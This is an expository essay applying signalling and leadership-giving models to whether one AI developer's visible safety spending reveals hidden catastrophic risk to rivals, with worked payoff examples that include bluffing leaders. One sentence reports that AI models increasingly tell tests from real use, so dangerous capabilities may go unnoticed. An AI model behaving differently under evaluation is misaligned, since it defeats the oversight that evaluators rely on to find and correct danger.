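# Can a company's visible safety spending tell its rivals how large a hidden risk is?

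## What a safety budget could tell a rival

In economics, signalling is conduct that lets others work out something they cannot see. A job applicant's hard degree or a manufacturer's long warranty gives strangers more reason to believe them than a bare assurance would. The idea also applies to companies that work with the same dangerous technology. One of them may have learned from its own tests how large the danger is. Its competitors have not seen the tests, but they can watch the company hire safety staff, hold a product back or let inspectors in, and try to work out what it knows. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop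 biological weapons.

Two such companies, A and B, build the same general kind of system. After months of tests, A has an estimate of how likely these systems are, whoever builds them, to cause a disaster that would ruin both companies. This estimate is A's private information, because it bears on B's decisions but B cannot observe it. The hidden risk is the size of the danger, which A knows and B does not. A then publicly invests in safety by hiring a new team of engineers, setting aside computing power for tests and delaying a release by three months. A visible investment is any safety measure that has a real cost and that rivals can observe. A is the leader because it acts first, and B is the follower because it responds, regardless of which has the better technology.

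In an invented example, the programme costs A 10 million dollars. It lowers each company's expected losses by 12 million if the danger is large and by 1 million if it is small. B could run its own programme with the same cost and effects. The lower chance of disaster is a public good, which means that both companies benefit whether or not they paid for it. B thinks the danger is equally likely to be large or small, so it values its own programme at 6.5 million and does not buy one. If B knew that the danger was large, it would buy the programme, because the expected saving of 12 million would exceed the cost.

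Even if B is fully convinced, it might not fund a programme of its own. Suppose A's programme has already removed the easiest part of the danger to remove, and a second programme would save B only 7 million. B then does better to rely on A's spending, which is called free-riding.

B might also match A's spending out of reciprocity, regardless of what A knows. A did something decent at its own expense, and B's managers feel that they should do their share. From outside, this looks just like a response to information. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) suggests a way to tell the two apart, which is to look at a case where everyone already knows what the spending is worth. A follower who copies out of reciprocity should still copy there, while one who was looking for information would learn nothing from the leader's spending.

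### Five facts that could lie behind the same spending

B has most reason to act if A's tests gave bad results for the whole technology. B should then run its own safety programme, provided a second one is still worth the money, and may also want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop and face a shared risk of disaster whenever capabilities run ahead of safety. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Racing is the only equilibrium in the model when the risk is low, but all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high enough.

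But A may have found a fault in its own product. B would then want to check its systems for the same fault and, if it found none, carry on, perhaps faster, since A has repairs to make. A's contracts might help B judge whether the fault is peculiar to A. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in professional services, treats the expected cost of indemnities and other promises to pay for failure as depending on the cases where the AI fails and the job needs human competence to put it right. If A offers its customers generous indemnities, a fault peculiar to its product looks less likely. If A refuses to offer them, B learns little, because a danger common to all such systems would make A just as wary of promising to pay.

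Safety may also cost A little, or pay for itself. A system that reliably does what its users ask is safer and sells better, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives how much firms would invest in safety for profit alone when one supplier provides a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value its investment adds. Safety spending by a firm that sells finished products would therefore be weaker evidence of a shared danger than the same spending by the supplier of the underlying model. In either case, if A's customers pay for a safety programme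 and B's customers want the same thing, B should match it, whatever it believes about disasters.

A's safety spending might instead mean only that A is ahead. If A's technology is a year ahead of B's, A loses little from a three-month delay, and B should hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race where unsafe actions brought faster progress but raised a player's own risk of a setback. It found that falling behind led players to act less safely.

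A can be ahead and right about the danger at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, the front-runner stops some distance beyond the safety threshold and waits while the firm behind races to catch up. Risk in their model depends only on the most advanced system, so the laggard adds none by closing the gap. So if B is behind, it could believe A's warning completely and still speed up.

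Finally, A may want B to slow down. Every engineer B moves to safety is one fewer working on the product that competes with A's. The rivalry gain is the benefit to A when B spends more on safety and slows down as a result, while A's own safety spending does not increase. If B thinks A's only motive is to slow it down, B should ignore the programme.

These facts can all be true at once, and B may not be the intended audience. A may have hired its new team to satisfy a regulator, or to stop its own researchers from leaving. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that every visible act of an AI company could be a signal, that the company cannot choose which of its acts carry ethical information, and that workers, customers, regulators and competitors may each read the same act differently.

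### Why an announcement is not enough

Instead of spending its 10 million, A could publish a statement that its tests show a large danger. This would be cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make, whether true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think economists are too quick to dismiss such statements. They imagine an employer with one demanding and one undemanding job, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. When Sally describes her ability, they suggest, a sensible listener asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" If high ability would make her bored in the undemanding job and low ability would make her miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she would want the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim, because she would say the same thing either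 way.

A is closer to the Sally who always wants the demanding job. B's programme costs A nothing and saves A 1 million even when the danger is small, so A always wants B to be alarmed. A rivalry gain strengthens the temptation to exaggerate. But Farrell and Rabin describe a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that a speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can still get a rough message across. If a false alarm would bring heavy regulation on both companies, B might believe that the danger is "serious" but disregard any exact figure.

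Reputation could also help make A's warnings believable. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) covers only people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting. Large AI companies face the same few rivals year after year, so A may not want to risk its credibility on one false warning.

### When B can believe the spending

A costly signal is an action that informs others because someone who knew the opposite to be true would not gain by taking it. For A's programme to be such a signal, it must be worth its cost to A when the danger is large but not when the danger is small, with B's response counted in both cases.

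Spence worked out the logic for hiring. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and pay *y* for *y* units of education. Others are worth 2 and pay only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay away if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones enrol if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though the education in the example teaches nobody anything. Spence's hidden fact changes what the signal costs. In A's case the cost is the same either way and the hidden fact changes the benefit, which serves as well:

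| Millions of dollars | Danger large | Danger small |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of A's programme | −10 | −10 |
| Losses A avoids through its own programme | +12 | +1 |
| Losses A avoids if B follows | +12 | +1 |
| A's net result | +14 | −8 |

With these payoffs, A spends only if the danger is large, so B can infer the danger from A's spending. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the leader acts differently for different hidden facts and so reveals them.

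A rivalry gain of 9 million in both columns raises A's net result to +23 million when the danger is large and +1 million when it is small. A would then spend in both cases if B were going to follow, so B can no longer treat the programme as evidence that the danger is large. A can still convince B by spending more. If it spent 12 million, with the extra money buying no extra protection, A would lose 1 million if the danger were small but still gain 21 million if it were large.

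B cannot infer the size of the danger from a company's safety spending if the company has enough to gain from misleading B when the danger is small. That could happen, since a lead over B is worth more in a market that is going to survive. Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar result about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to destroy them. They argue that money already spent does little to reassure adversaries, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one and will pay whatever the restrained state would.

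The form of the cost therefore matters as well as its size. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds. A could spend money at the start, for example to build a test laboratory. It could take on costs that continue into the future, such as a payroll for the next five years. It could take on costs that its later conduct can offset, such as a deposit it gets back if it keeps to its safety plan. Or it could make a public commitment that is painful to break, such as a promise not to release a system that fails its tests. The promise requires little spending when A makes it, so B has to judge whether breaking it would hurt A more than a delayed release.

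In a pooling equilibrium, the leader acts the same way whatever the hidden fact is, so its action reveals nothing. Spence found one version in which nobody buys education and another in which everybody does because employers hold its absence against an applicant. A job requirement can therefore last indefinitely without conveying any information. Safety teams could become equally uninformative if customers and regulators shun every company that lacks one, since A would then have one regardless of its test results. Spence adds that signals must be available in suitable sizes. With the benefits in the table, spending 1 million would be worthwhile for A even if the danger were small, and spending 30 million would not be worthwhile even if the danger were large. If A had only those two options, B could learn nothing from its choice.

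### What A knows and what A does

The size of the danger is a hidden fact, which A discovered but did not choose. Whether A's new team does any real safety work is a hidden action, because A chooses it and B cannot see it. The two are easy to confuse because B looks at the same budget for evidence of both.

Suppose A moves existing engineers into a renamed department and announces a 10 million programme, but pays only half a million more than before. Rosenstock calls this weakness "fakeability", the ease of sending a signal without doing what it stands for. If A knows the danger is small, it now comes out ahead, because it pays half a million and saves 1 million from B's response. B can therefore no longer tell from the announcement whether the danger is large or small, and A's work protects B less than B thinks.

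Wasted spending, on the other hand, can still inform B. Suppose A spends the full 10 million on useless paperwork, and B is certain that the money is gone. B's programme is worth 12 million to A if the danger is large but only 1 million if it is small, so A would spend 10 million to prompt it only if the danger is large. B can therefore still draw the right conclusion about the danger, even though A has done nothing to reduce it.

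By contrast, an outside inspector who finds the engineers running real tests has settled the question of hidden action, but B must still infer what the tests showed. If the inspector publishes the results, B doesn't need a signal. Some work is easy to check. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of environmental ratings, contrasts the closure of a coal boiler, which outsiders can verify physically, with a net-zero pledge, which costs little. AI is harder to check because, as Patell and Guest point out, an outsider would have to confirm both how the known systems behave and that no undisclosed ones exist.

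B also can't learn more from A's spending than A itself knows. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A might then spend little in good faith, and B would learn only that A had found nothing. The size of the risk may also change with each new system, in which case last year's budget would be evidence only about the systems A had then.

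No single kind of evidence answers the whole question. Formal models can show when spending would inform a follower who reasons as the model assumes. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin 1998), for example, models leaders who have a motive to mislead. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the hidden fact and so can check whether followers respond to a leader's knowledge or to a leader's generosity, though the sums at stake are usually small. Statistical studies of many real firms can show whether safety spending is associated with fewer accidents or with more spending by rivals, but the researcher seldom knows what the firms knew. Internal records disclosed in lawsuits show what a company knew and when, but only for companies that are sued. Histories of particular events, such as one AI company's delayed release and its rivals' next moves, show the order in which things happened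 but often leave open whether the rivals were following the first company or reacting to the same news.

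## Models in which an informed leader gives first

Economists developed most of this theory for teams and charities. In these models, one member of a team knows how much a project is worth, or one donor knows whether a charity does any good, and the others see what that person gives before deciding what to give. The models also describe safety spending if "giving" means paying for a safety programme and the reward is a lower chance of a disaster that would hit everyone.

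### Two companies and three possible dangers

Potters and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand. A leader and a follower each have one unit of money, which they can keep or contribute to a joint activity. Player *i* ends up with

1 − *x_i* + *m*(*x_L* + *x_F*)

where *x* is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who does not. Each contribution returns *m* to both players, whoever made it. The value of *m* is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and only the leader knows which it is.

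In the example of companies A and B, a safety programme costs 10 million dollars, and *m* is the amount it saves each company in expected losses, divided by that cost. If *m* is 0, the danger is so small that a programme saves neither company anything. If *m* is 0.75, a programme saves each company 7.5 million. The combined saving of 15 million exceeds the cost, but neither company would buy the programme for its own benefit alone. If *m* is 1.5, a programme saves each company 15 million, so either would buy it alone.

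If both companies know *m*, each pays only if it is greater than 1. Both pay when *m* is 1.5, and neither pays when it is 0 or 0.75. The 0.75 case is a free-rider problem. Each company would lose 2.5 million by paying for its own programme, although each would be 5 million better off if both paid.

Suppose that only A knows *m*, and that B cannot see what A does. B then relies on the average of the three values, 0.75, and keeps its money because that is less than 1. Since A cannot influence B, A pays only when *m* is 1.5.

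If B sees A's choice before making its own, it can learn about *m*. Whatever B does, A gains by contributing when *m* is 1.5 and loses by contributing when *m* is 0. A contribution therefore rules out 0. If A also contributes at 0.75, the average *m* given a contribution is (0.75 + 1.5)/2, or 1.125. If A contributes only at 1.5, the average is 1.5. Both averages exceed 1, so B should contribute too. If A doesn't contribute, *m* cannot be 1.5 and its average is at most 0.375, so B shouldn't contribute either.

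A can therefore expect B to copy it. Paying returns 2*m* to A and holding back returns 1, so A pays whenever *m* is more than 0.5, which here means when it is 0.75 or 1.5. These are exactly the cases in which a programme is worth more to the two companies together than it costs. Potters and colleagues describe this as the game's only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an outcome in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit what the other player does.

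| Value of *m* | Both know *m* | Only A knows, B can't see A's choice | Only A knows, B sees A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither pays | Neither pays | Neither pays |
| 0.75 | Neither pays | Neither pays | Both pay |
| 1.5 | Both pay | Only A pays | Both pay |
| Average combined payoff, in units | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

The last row follows from the payoff formula by simple arithmetic. The two companies do better when only A knows *m* and B can watch what A does than when both know *m*. The difference comes entirely from the middle case, where *m* is 0.75. There B pays 10 million for a programme that saves it 7.5 million, because it cannot tell a moderate danger from a grave one. If B knew *m*, it would not pay, and then A would not pay either. B still does better on average without knowing *m*, with a payoff of 1.83 units against 1.67 when both companies know it.

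In signalling terms, A's spending separates "no danger" from the other two cases but pools moderate danger with grave danger. B gains from copying A only if grave dangers are common enough. If moderate dangers were three times as likely as grave ones, the expected return when A contributes would be about 0.94, and B would lose money on average by always copying A. B therefore needs some idea of both A's budget and how often a company in A's position finds a grave danger.

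### A leader who chooses how much to spend

A real safety budget can be any size, and its size might show how large the danger is, not merely that there is one. Hermalin analysed a leader who can likewise choose any level of effort, and Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, sets out a three-member version of Hermalin's model. In the general model, a team of *N* members produces output equal to θ times the sum of their efforts and shares it equally. A member who makes an effort of *e* lowers their own payoff by *e*²/2, so each further unit of effort lowers it by more than the last. Only the leader knows θ, the value of effort, which can be any number from zero upwards.

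A member who is sure of θ gets back only θ/*N* from one more unit of effort, because the rest goes to the others, and so chooses an effort of θ/*N*. The team as a whole would do best if everyone chose an effort of θ. In a team of two, each member therefore makes half the best effort, even when nothing is hidden.

Followers would have no reason to believe an announcement of θ, because the leader shares in their output and so always wants θ to seem high. *Leading the Ignorant*, a later paper on the same problem, summarises Hermalin's answer, which is that the leader puts in more visible effort when the return θ is high. Nothing else the leader does matters in the model. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, object that the model excludes leaders who inspire people.

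How much more effort is enough? The following calculation is a fresh one from the assumptions above, not a copy of Hermalin's own. Suppose that the leader's effort is *k*θ for some fixed number *k*. A follower who sees the effort *e* infers that θ is *e*/*k*, and works at *e*/(*kN*). There are *N* − 1 followers, so the leader's payoff is

(θ/*N*) × [*e* + (*N* − 1)*e*/(*kN*)] − *e*²/2

One more unit of effort costs the leader *e*. It brings in (θ/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)/(*kN*)], where the second term in the brackets is the extra work it draws from the followers. The leader stops where the two are equal. The followers' inference also has to be correct, so *e* must equal *k*θ. Putting this in gives *k*² − *k*/*N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*² = 0, and the positive solution is

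*k* = (1 + √(4*N* − 3))/(2*N*)

For three members, the formula gives an effort of 2θ/3, which matches the solution Zhou reports from Hermalin's paper. The formula assumes that the lowest possible value of θ is zero. A leader who finds the lowest value has no lower one to rule out and so chooses an effort of only θ/*N*, which fits the rule *k*θ only when θ is zero.

In a team of two where only the leader knows θ, the leader works at 0.81θ, compared with 0.5θ if both members knew it. The follower works at 0.5θ in both cases. The total surplus, meaning output minus both members' costs, is 0.86θ² when only the leader knows θ and 0.75θ² when both do. The maximum possible is 1.0θ². The result is again better when θ is hidden from the follower, this time because the leader has to work harder to be believed.

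That improvement benefits only the follower. Compared with the case where both know θ, the follower's payoff rises from 0.375θ² to 0.53θ², while the leader's falls from 0.375θ² to 0.33θ². The leader would rather give 0.5θ, but a follower who expects it to give 0.81θ would then conclude that θ was only 62 per cent of its true value. If A could prove its test results to B at no cost, A would prefer to do that and spend less. A company that spends heavily on visible safety may therefore lack a cheap way to prove what it found.

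Adding more companies weakens the effect. In a team of ten, the leader works at 0.35θ, compared with 0.1θ if all knew θ. But each of the nine followers still works at only 0.1θ, because followers free-ride even when they believe the leader. Leading by example closes about 43 per cent of the gap between the surplus with full knowledge and the best possible surplus in a team of two, but only about 5 per cent in a team of ten.

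Zhou also considers a chain of three, in which the second member sees only the leader and the third sees only the second. The second member now has to convince the third, so its effort is 0.54θ instead of 0.33θ, and the leader's effort rises to 0.73θ. The surplus rises from 1.0θ² to about 1.14θ², compared with a maximum of 1.5θ². The gain disappears if the third member can see the leader directly, because the second then has nothing to reveal. Zhou concludes that a charity should approach donors one after another without showing later donors the full history of gifts. Companies can rarely arrange this with visible investments. When A delays a product, all of its rivals usually find out at once, and none of them has to spend extra to pass the news on.

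### When one programme makes the next less useful

In both models, a programme is worth the same however many others came before it. Safety work often has diminishing returns instead, as in the earlier case where A's programme had removed the easiest part of the danger and a second was worth less than its price. Diminishing returns lead to what economists call crowding out, where people want to give less when others give more. In *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, Vesterlund (2002) identifies the absence of crowding out as the main difference between Hermalin's team and a public good. She notes that if Hermalin's leader could commit to a single contribution to a public good, a charity would often raise more by not announcing that contribution.

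She builds on Hal Varian's 1994 result about a leader who has no private information. For example, suppose A and B each have 12 million dollars to divide between safety and everything else. Each company's satisfaction is the square root of what it keeps plus the square root of the two companies' total safety spending, so the first million matters more than the tenth. Both know the danger is real. If they choose at the same time, each gives 4 million to safety.

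If A goes first and cannot add anything later, it gives nothing, because B would cut its own spending by half a million for every million A gave. A million from A would therefore add only half a million to total safety spending. B pays 6 million by itself, and total spending falls from 8 million to 6 million because A moved first. A small safety budget at A may reflect its confidence that B will pay instead, so B should not take it as evidence that the danger is small.

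Vesterlund doubts that a first giver can stop at one gift, since no fundraiser would turn down a second. If A can add more later, total spending goes back to 8 million, and neither the order of moves nor whether B sees the first gift makes a difference. Company budgets are probably closer to this case, because A can hire more safety staff next year. But if first givers can always add more, charities must have some other reason to announce their first gifts.

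Her explanation is that the first gift carries information. In her model, the project is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. The first giver can pay to find out which, and the second giver cannot see whether the first has done so. In the case of the two companies, the danger is either real or absent, and A can buy tests that show which. The table applies her formulas to the 12 million dollar budgets when the danger is real and the tests cost almost nothing.

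| Millions of dollars | A gives | B gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows whether the danger is real | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Both know, and choose at the same time | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both know, and A gives first and only once | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A knows, and B can't see A's gift | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Only A knows, and B sees A's gift | 5.1 | 3.4 | 8.6 |

When B can't see A's gift, it gives nothing, even though it can work out that A has run the tests. B reasons that A will pay if the danger is real and that nobody needs to pay if it is not, so it free-rides on A's knowledge as well as its money. Showing the gift to B raises the total by 2.6 million and lets A give less, so here A has a purely selfish reason to make its safety spending visible.

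In the last row, an A that had found no danger would have no reason to mislead B, because safety spending would then be worthless to A too. An A that had run no tests would have a reason, because it thinks the danger may well be real and would like B to spend more. It would willingly give 4 million if B then believed it was informed. The pretence stops being worthwhile only at about 5.1 million, so an informed A has to give at least that much to be believed.

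B's reply also shows how hard it can be to detect a successful signal. B believes A completely and gives 3.4 million, more than double the 1.3 million it would have given had it stayed uninformed. It would have given 4 million had both known from the start, but A's large gift has already met part of the need. Someone who only compared B's spending with A's might conclude that B had ignored the warning.

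In *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni 2006), the project can be worthless, fairly good or very good. The middle possibility brings back the temptation to exaggerate, because a leader with a fairly good project wants others to give as if it were very good. To show that a project is very good, the leader must therefore make a "distinctively large" gift, larger than it would have been if everyone had known the truth. The gift must be large enough that a leader with a fairly good project would lose as much by making it as they could gain by fooling the others.

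The 12 million dollar example also covers this case. An A that knows the danger is half as important has the same payoffs as an A that thinks it equally likely to be fully important or absent. To show that the danger is grave rather than moderate, A must again give about 5.1 million dollars. The signal works because A values extra safety more when the danger is greater, so the same sacrifice is easier to justify.

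Andreoni adds that when there are many givers, the leader's extra money mostly replaces what others would have given, so the total is almost the same as if everyone had known the truth. He also notes that if very good projects are much more common than fairly good ones, a leader might make an ordinary gift that shows only that the project is not worthless. He argues against this outcome because the leader could give again later, and followers would draw conclusions if it didn't. His argument holds only if followers watch every later gift as closely as the first.

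Followers can also respond to a first gift for reasons unrelated to what the leader privately knows. Vesterlund cites work by Andreoni on projects that need a minimum sum to start. Nobody gives if they expect the project to fall short, and a large first gift removes that fear. A shared testing laboratory might be such a project. If A paid for half the building, B might pay for the rest without having learned anything new about the danger.

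### Waiting for someone else to pay

In Andreoni's model, the leader pays to learn the quality of the project and then makes an oversized gift to prove it, while the followers get the same information for free. Everyone therefore wants a leader to appear immediately but would prefer that someone else do it.

If all the costs are public, the richest donor gives at once. The project is worth less the later it starts, so if everyone waited, donors would drop out as possible leaders one by one until only the richest still found it worthwhile to lead. The richest donor can see that no one else will ever go first, and so gains nothing by waiting. If that donor gives nothing, the others can infer that the donor looked into the project and found it poor.

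Andreoni expects delay if each person knows only their own cost of finding out. Nobody can be sure of being the natural leader, so each waits in case another moves first. Those who would gain most relative to their costs wait least. He only outlines this argument and leaves the full solution to other work. If he is right, an industry in which no company has moved is hard to interpret, because several companies may suspect a danger while each hopes that another will pay for the tests and for the delay that would make the results believable. The first to move would probably be a rich company that can test cheaply.

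Instead of signaling with a large gift, A could share the facts, for example by offering to pay for B to run the tests itself. Andreoni argues that followers would refuse such an offer, because their ignorance forces the leader to make the large gift. In his example, learning the truth costs each follower one cent, while the leader's signal costs 10 dollars per follower. An informed follower would lose almost 10 dollars' worth of the leader's generosity, so it would want at least 10 dollars to accept the one-cent information. This suggests that B could decline to look at A's test results even if it took the danger seriously. The argument depends on B being sure that A will make the large gift if B refuses.

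A leader could also promise a large gift and never pay it. Charities deal with this by collecting the money first or by making donors sign binding contracts, and some have successfully sued donors who backed out. An AI company's announced safety budget is a weaker commitment than such a contract if nobody outside the company can enforce it.

Some foundations pledge money only if other donors raise a matching sum. The Kresge Foundation reported cancelling 675,000 dollars of its grants in 2000, when it paid out almost 108 million. Andreoni infers that the threat to withdraw is rarely credible and that donors probably treat such pledges as certain. A company that promised to hold back a product only as long as its rivals did the same would need a better record of carrying out its threats to be credible.

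A government subsidy for lead gifts reduces the sacrifice that makes them believable, so Andreoni expects it to achieve nothing or to make matters worse. If a government paid half of A's safety costs, A would have to run a bigger programme to convince B of the same thing. But a government can also lead by studying the projects and funding only the good ones. Other donors can learn from its choice because its budget is limited, and funding a poor project would leave less for a better one.

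### Why a vaguer signal can work better

In Hermalin's model, followers learn the exact value of effort and free-ride as much as that value allows. In the game of Potters and colleagues, B learns only that *m* is not zero, and contributes in a case where it would not if it knew *m* exactly. Komai (2004), in *An Economic Theory of Leadership*, finds the same pattern for voluntary contributions to a public good. Expected contributions are higher when the leader cannot reveal everything than when the leader reveals everything or everyone knows the facts.

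The reason is that followers who cannot tell the cases apart must choose one response for all of them. If spending is justified on average, they spend in every case, including those that would not justify it on their own. More detail would let them identify the cases in which holding back is more profitable. So a simple decision, such as not releasing a product, might influence rivals more than a finely graded safety budget that reveals the size of the danger. None of these economists tested that comparison on companies.

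In *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, Komai and Stegeman (2010) model a group with a better-informed leader, whose action reveals part of what the leader knows. The group reaches the best possible outcome without binding contracts if the leader meets a credibility condition. Otherwise, the followers ignore the leader and the group does very badly. Komai and Stegeman find that this failure is more likely in large organisations.

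A variation on the two-company game shows one way size can do this. Let *m* be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.75, and suppose that the followers copy whatever the leader does. With two companies, A pays whenever 2*m* is more than 1, which means *m* is above 0.5. The average value of *m* when A pays is then 1.125, so B is right to copy. With ten companies, A's payment brings in nine others, so A pays whenever 10*m* is more than 1, which means *m* is above 0.1. The average is then 0.925, and a follower who always copied would lose money on average. With more followers, A gains from leading at lower values of *m*, so they learn less from its decision to pay.

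Komai and Stegeman find that several leaders, or one leader with high costs, can restore credibility. In the same example, if A's programme cost three times as much as anyone else's, A would pay only when *m* was above 0.3. The average would rise to 1.025, and followers could safely copy again. B should therefore take a measure more seriously if it costs A more than a similar measure would cost B.

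### Conditions for following

B follows A under similar conditions in these models. B must believe that A has learned something rather than guessed, which is why the leader in Vesterlund's model has to give more than an optimist would. B must also see the spending, be sure that A cannot take it back, and judge that it would not have been worthwhile for a company that had found a smaller danger. Finally, B's own programme must still be worth its cost once A's is in place, which is least likely where one company's safety measures substitute for the other's.

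The models also assume that a programme protects A and B equally, so A never discovers a fault that only its own product has. They assume that B knows what A wants and how much A can afford, so B can calculate how large a gift would be convincing. Real rivals would have to estimate both.

The most important assumption these models share is that the leader and follower do not compete. A donor to a hospital loses no customers by giving first, and it doesn't profit when the next donor has less money left. The leader wants the follower's gift only because it provides more of the public good. This limits the temptation to exaggerate, because a leader who knows that the good is worthless gains nothing from a follower's gift. If A and B sell rival products, the rivalry gain removes that limit, because A benefits from B's spending even when A knows that the spending does no good.

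## Models in which the follower is also a competitor

Competition can change the game of Potters and colleagues in two ways. Safety spending may slow any company that pays for it, which makes both leading and following cost more. Or A may have a rivalry gain, which tempts it to raise a false alarm. Both can be true of the same two companies, but they affect B's willingness to follow differently, so it helps to add them separately. The calculations below are new. As before, each company can keep one unit of money (10 million dollars) or spend it on a safety programme that returns *m* to both, and only A knows whether *m* is 0, 0.75 or 1.5.

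### When safety spending slows the spender

Suppose each programme also moves *r* units of profit from the company that runs it to its rival, because its engineers have less time for the product and some customers leave. Player *i*, whose rival is *j*, now ends up with

1 − *x_i* + *m*(*x_L* + *x_F*) + *r*(*x_j* − *x_i*)

If both companies spend, neither takes business from the other, so the last term is zero. If *r* is 0.25 and A spends alone, A loses 2.5 million dollars of business to B on top of the 10 million.

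B's programme now costs it 1 + *r*, so B follows only if it expects *m* to be at least that large. When *r* is 1/8 or less, the outcome is the same as without rivalry. B can still copy A every time, because the average *m* is 1.125 when A spends at both *m* = 0.75 and *m* = 1.5. A has no new reason to hold back, since B's programme will slow B as much as A's slows A.

Above 1/8, B would lose money by always copying. Suppose A then spent only when the danger was grave. B would be glad to copy it, and A would be tempted to spend when the danger was moderate too, since being copied would bring A 1.5 units instead of 1. In equilibrium, neither company is fully predictable. A always spends when *m* is 1.5 and spends with probability *p* when *m* is 0.75, and B follows with probability *q*. B is willing to go either way only if the average *m* behind A's spending equals B's cost:

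(0.75*p* + 1.5)/(*p* + 1) = 1 + *r*, which gives *p* = (0.5 − *r*)/(0.25 + *r*)

When *m* is 0.75, A is willing to go either way only if spending brings in as much as holding back:

0.75(1 + *q*) − *r*(1 − *q*) = 1, which gives *q* = (0.25 + *r*)/(0.75 + *r*)

At *r* = 0.25, both probabilities are one half. They can stand for things the other company cannot see, such as how cautious A's board is that year, so managers need not be choosing at random.

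When *r* is above 1/2, B's programme is not worthwhile even if the danger is grave, because 1.5 is less than 1 + *r*. A would then be spending alone, which is not worthwhile either, so neither spends.

| *r* | A spends when *m* is 0.75 | B follows if A spends | Average combined payoff, only A knows *m* | Average combined payoff, both know *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always | Always | 3.67 | 3.33 |
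| 0.25 | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 15% of the time | 57% of the time | 3.08 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | Never | A never spends | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without rivalry, the two companies' combined payoff was higher when B had to guess *m* from A's behaviour. Once *r* passes 1/8, it is higher when both know *m*, because rivalry makes a guessing B ignore many warnings about grave dangers. Proof of A's test results is therefore worth more between competitors than between partners. At *r* = 0.25, only A gains from it. A's average payoff rises from 1.38 units when only A knows *m* to 1.67 when both do. B's falls from 1.75 to 1.67, because it loses the cases where A spends on a moderate danger and B benefits without spending.

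If A has no proof, it can spend more. Suppose it spends an extra 5 million dollars that buys no protection and does not slow its product. With a moderate danger, A would have 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit if B followed, the same as if A had done nothing. The larger budget is clearly worthwhile only if the danger is grave, so B can take it as evidence of grave danger and follow every time. This works for any *r* between 1/8 and 1/2.

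Above 1/2, no budget is large enough to persuade B to spend. B may be certain that the danger is grave and still refuse, even though each company would have 3 units if both spent and only 1 if neither did. B would need assurance that it won't fall behind, which a signal could not provide but a binding agreement or a regulation covering both companies could.

### When the leader profits from a false alarm

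Now suppose spending no longer slows the spender in general, but A gains *g* units if B runs a programme. This adds *g·x_F* to A's payoff and leaves B's the same as in the original game.

If *g* is 1 or less, B can keep copying A, because an A that has found no danger would have to spend one unit to gain *g*, which is not worth it. If *g* is more than 1, that A would profit from bluffing whenever B was sure to follow. But if A spent in all three cases, B would learn nothing from the spending, the average *m* would be 0.75, and B would not spend.

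In equilibrium, A always spends when *m* is 0.75 or 1.5, and spends a quarter of the time when *m* is 0. When A spends, the average *m* is therefore (0.75 + 1.5)/2.25 = 1, so B does equally well by following or holding back. B follows with probability 1/*g*, so A breaks even on average when it bluffs by spending at an *m* of 0.

One in nine of A's programmes is therefore a bluff, however much A stands to gain. B follows less often when A's gain is larger, half the time if *g* is 2 and one time in five if *g* is 5. Most of A's warnings are true, but B ignores many of them because it knows what A would gain from being believed.

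This leaves the honest leader worse off. When the danger is grave, A ends up with 4 units if *g* is 1 and B always follows, but with 3.25 if *g* is 2, even though B's programme would then be worth more to A. B loses too, because half the time it passes up a programme that would have cost it 10 million dollars and saved it 15 million. A would be better off if it could give up the rivalry gain, for instance by promising not to take B's customers during B's safety work.

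A can also remove B's doubt by spending as much as it stands to gain, which is $20 million if *g* is 2. This works at any value of *g*, provided A can afford it, because B always wants to follow if it believes the danger is grave.

Alternatively, B could check A's warning with tests of its own. If there is a chance *v* that, after A spends, these tests show B the true *m* before it has to decide, a bluff succeeds with probability 1 − *v* at most, so it is not profitable if *g*(1 − *v*) is 1 or less. A 50 per cent chance of exposure is enough to stop all bluffing at *g* = 2, and 80 per cent is enough at *g* = 5. B can then trust even the warnings it cannot confirm, because bluffing would not be profitable for A. However, the tests would sometimes show that the danger was only moderate, and B would then leave A to pay alone.

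### Private warnings in an AI race

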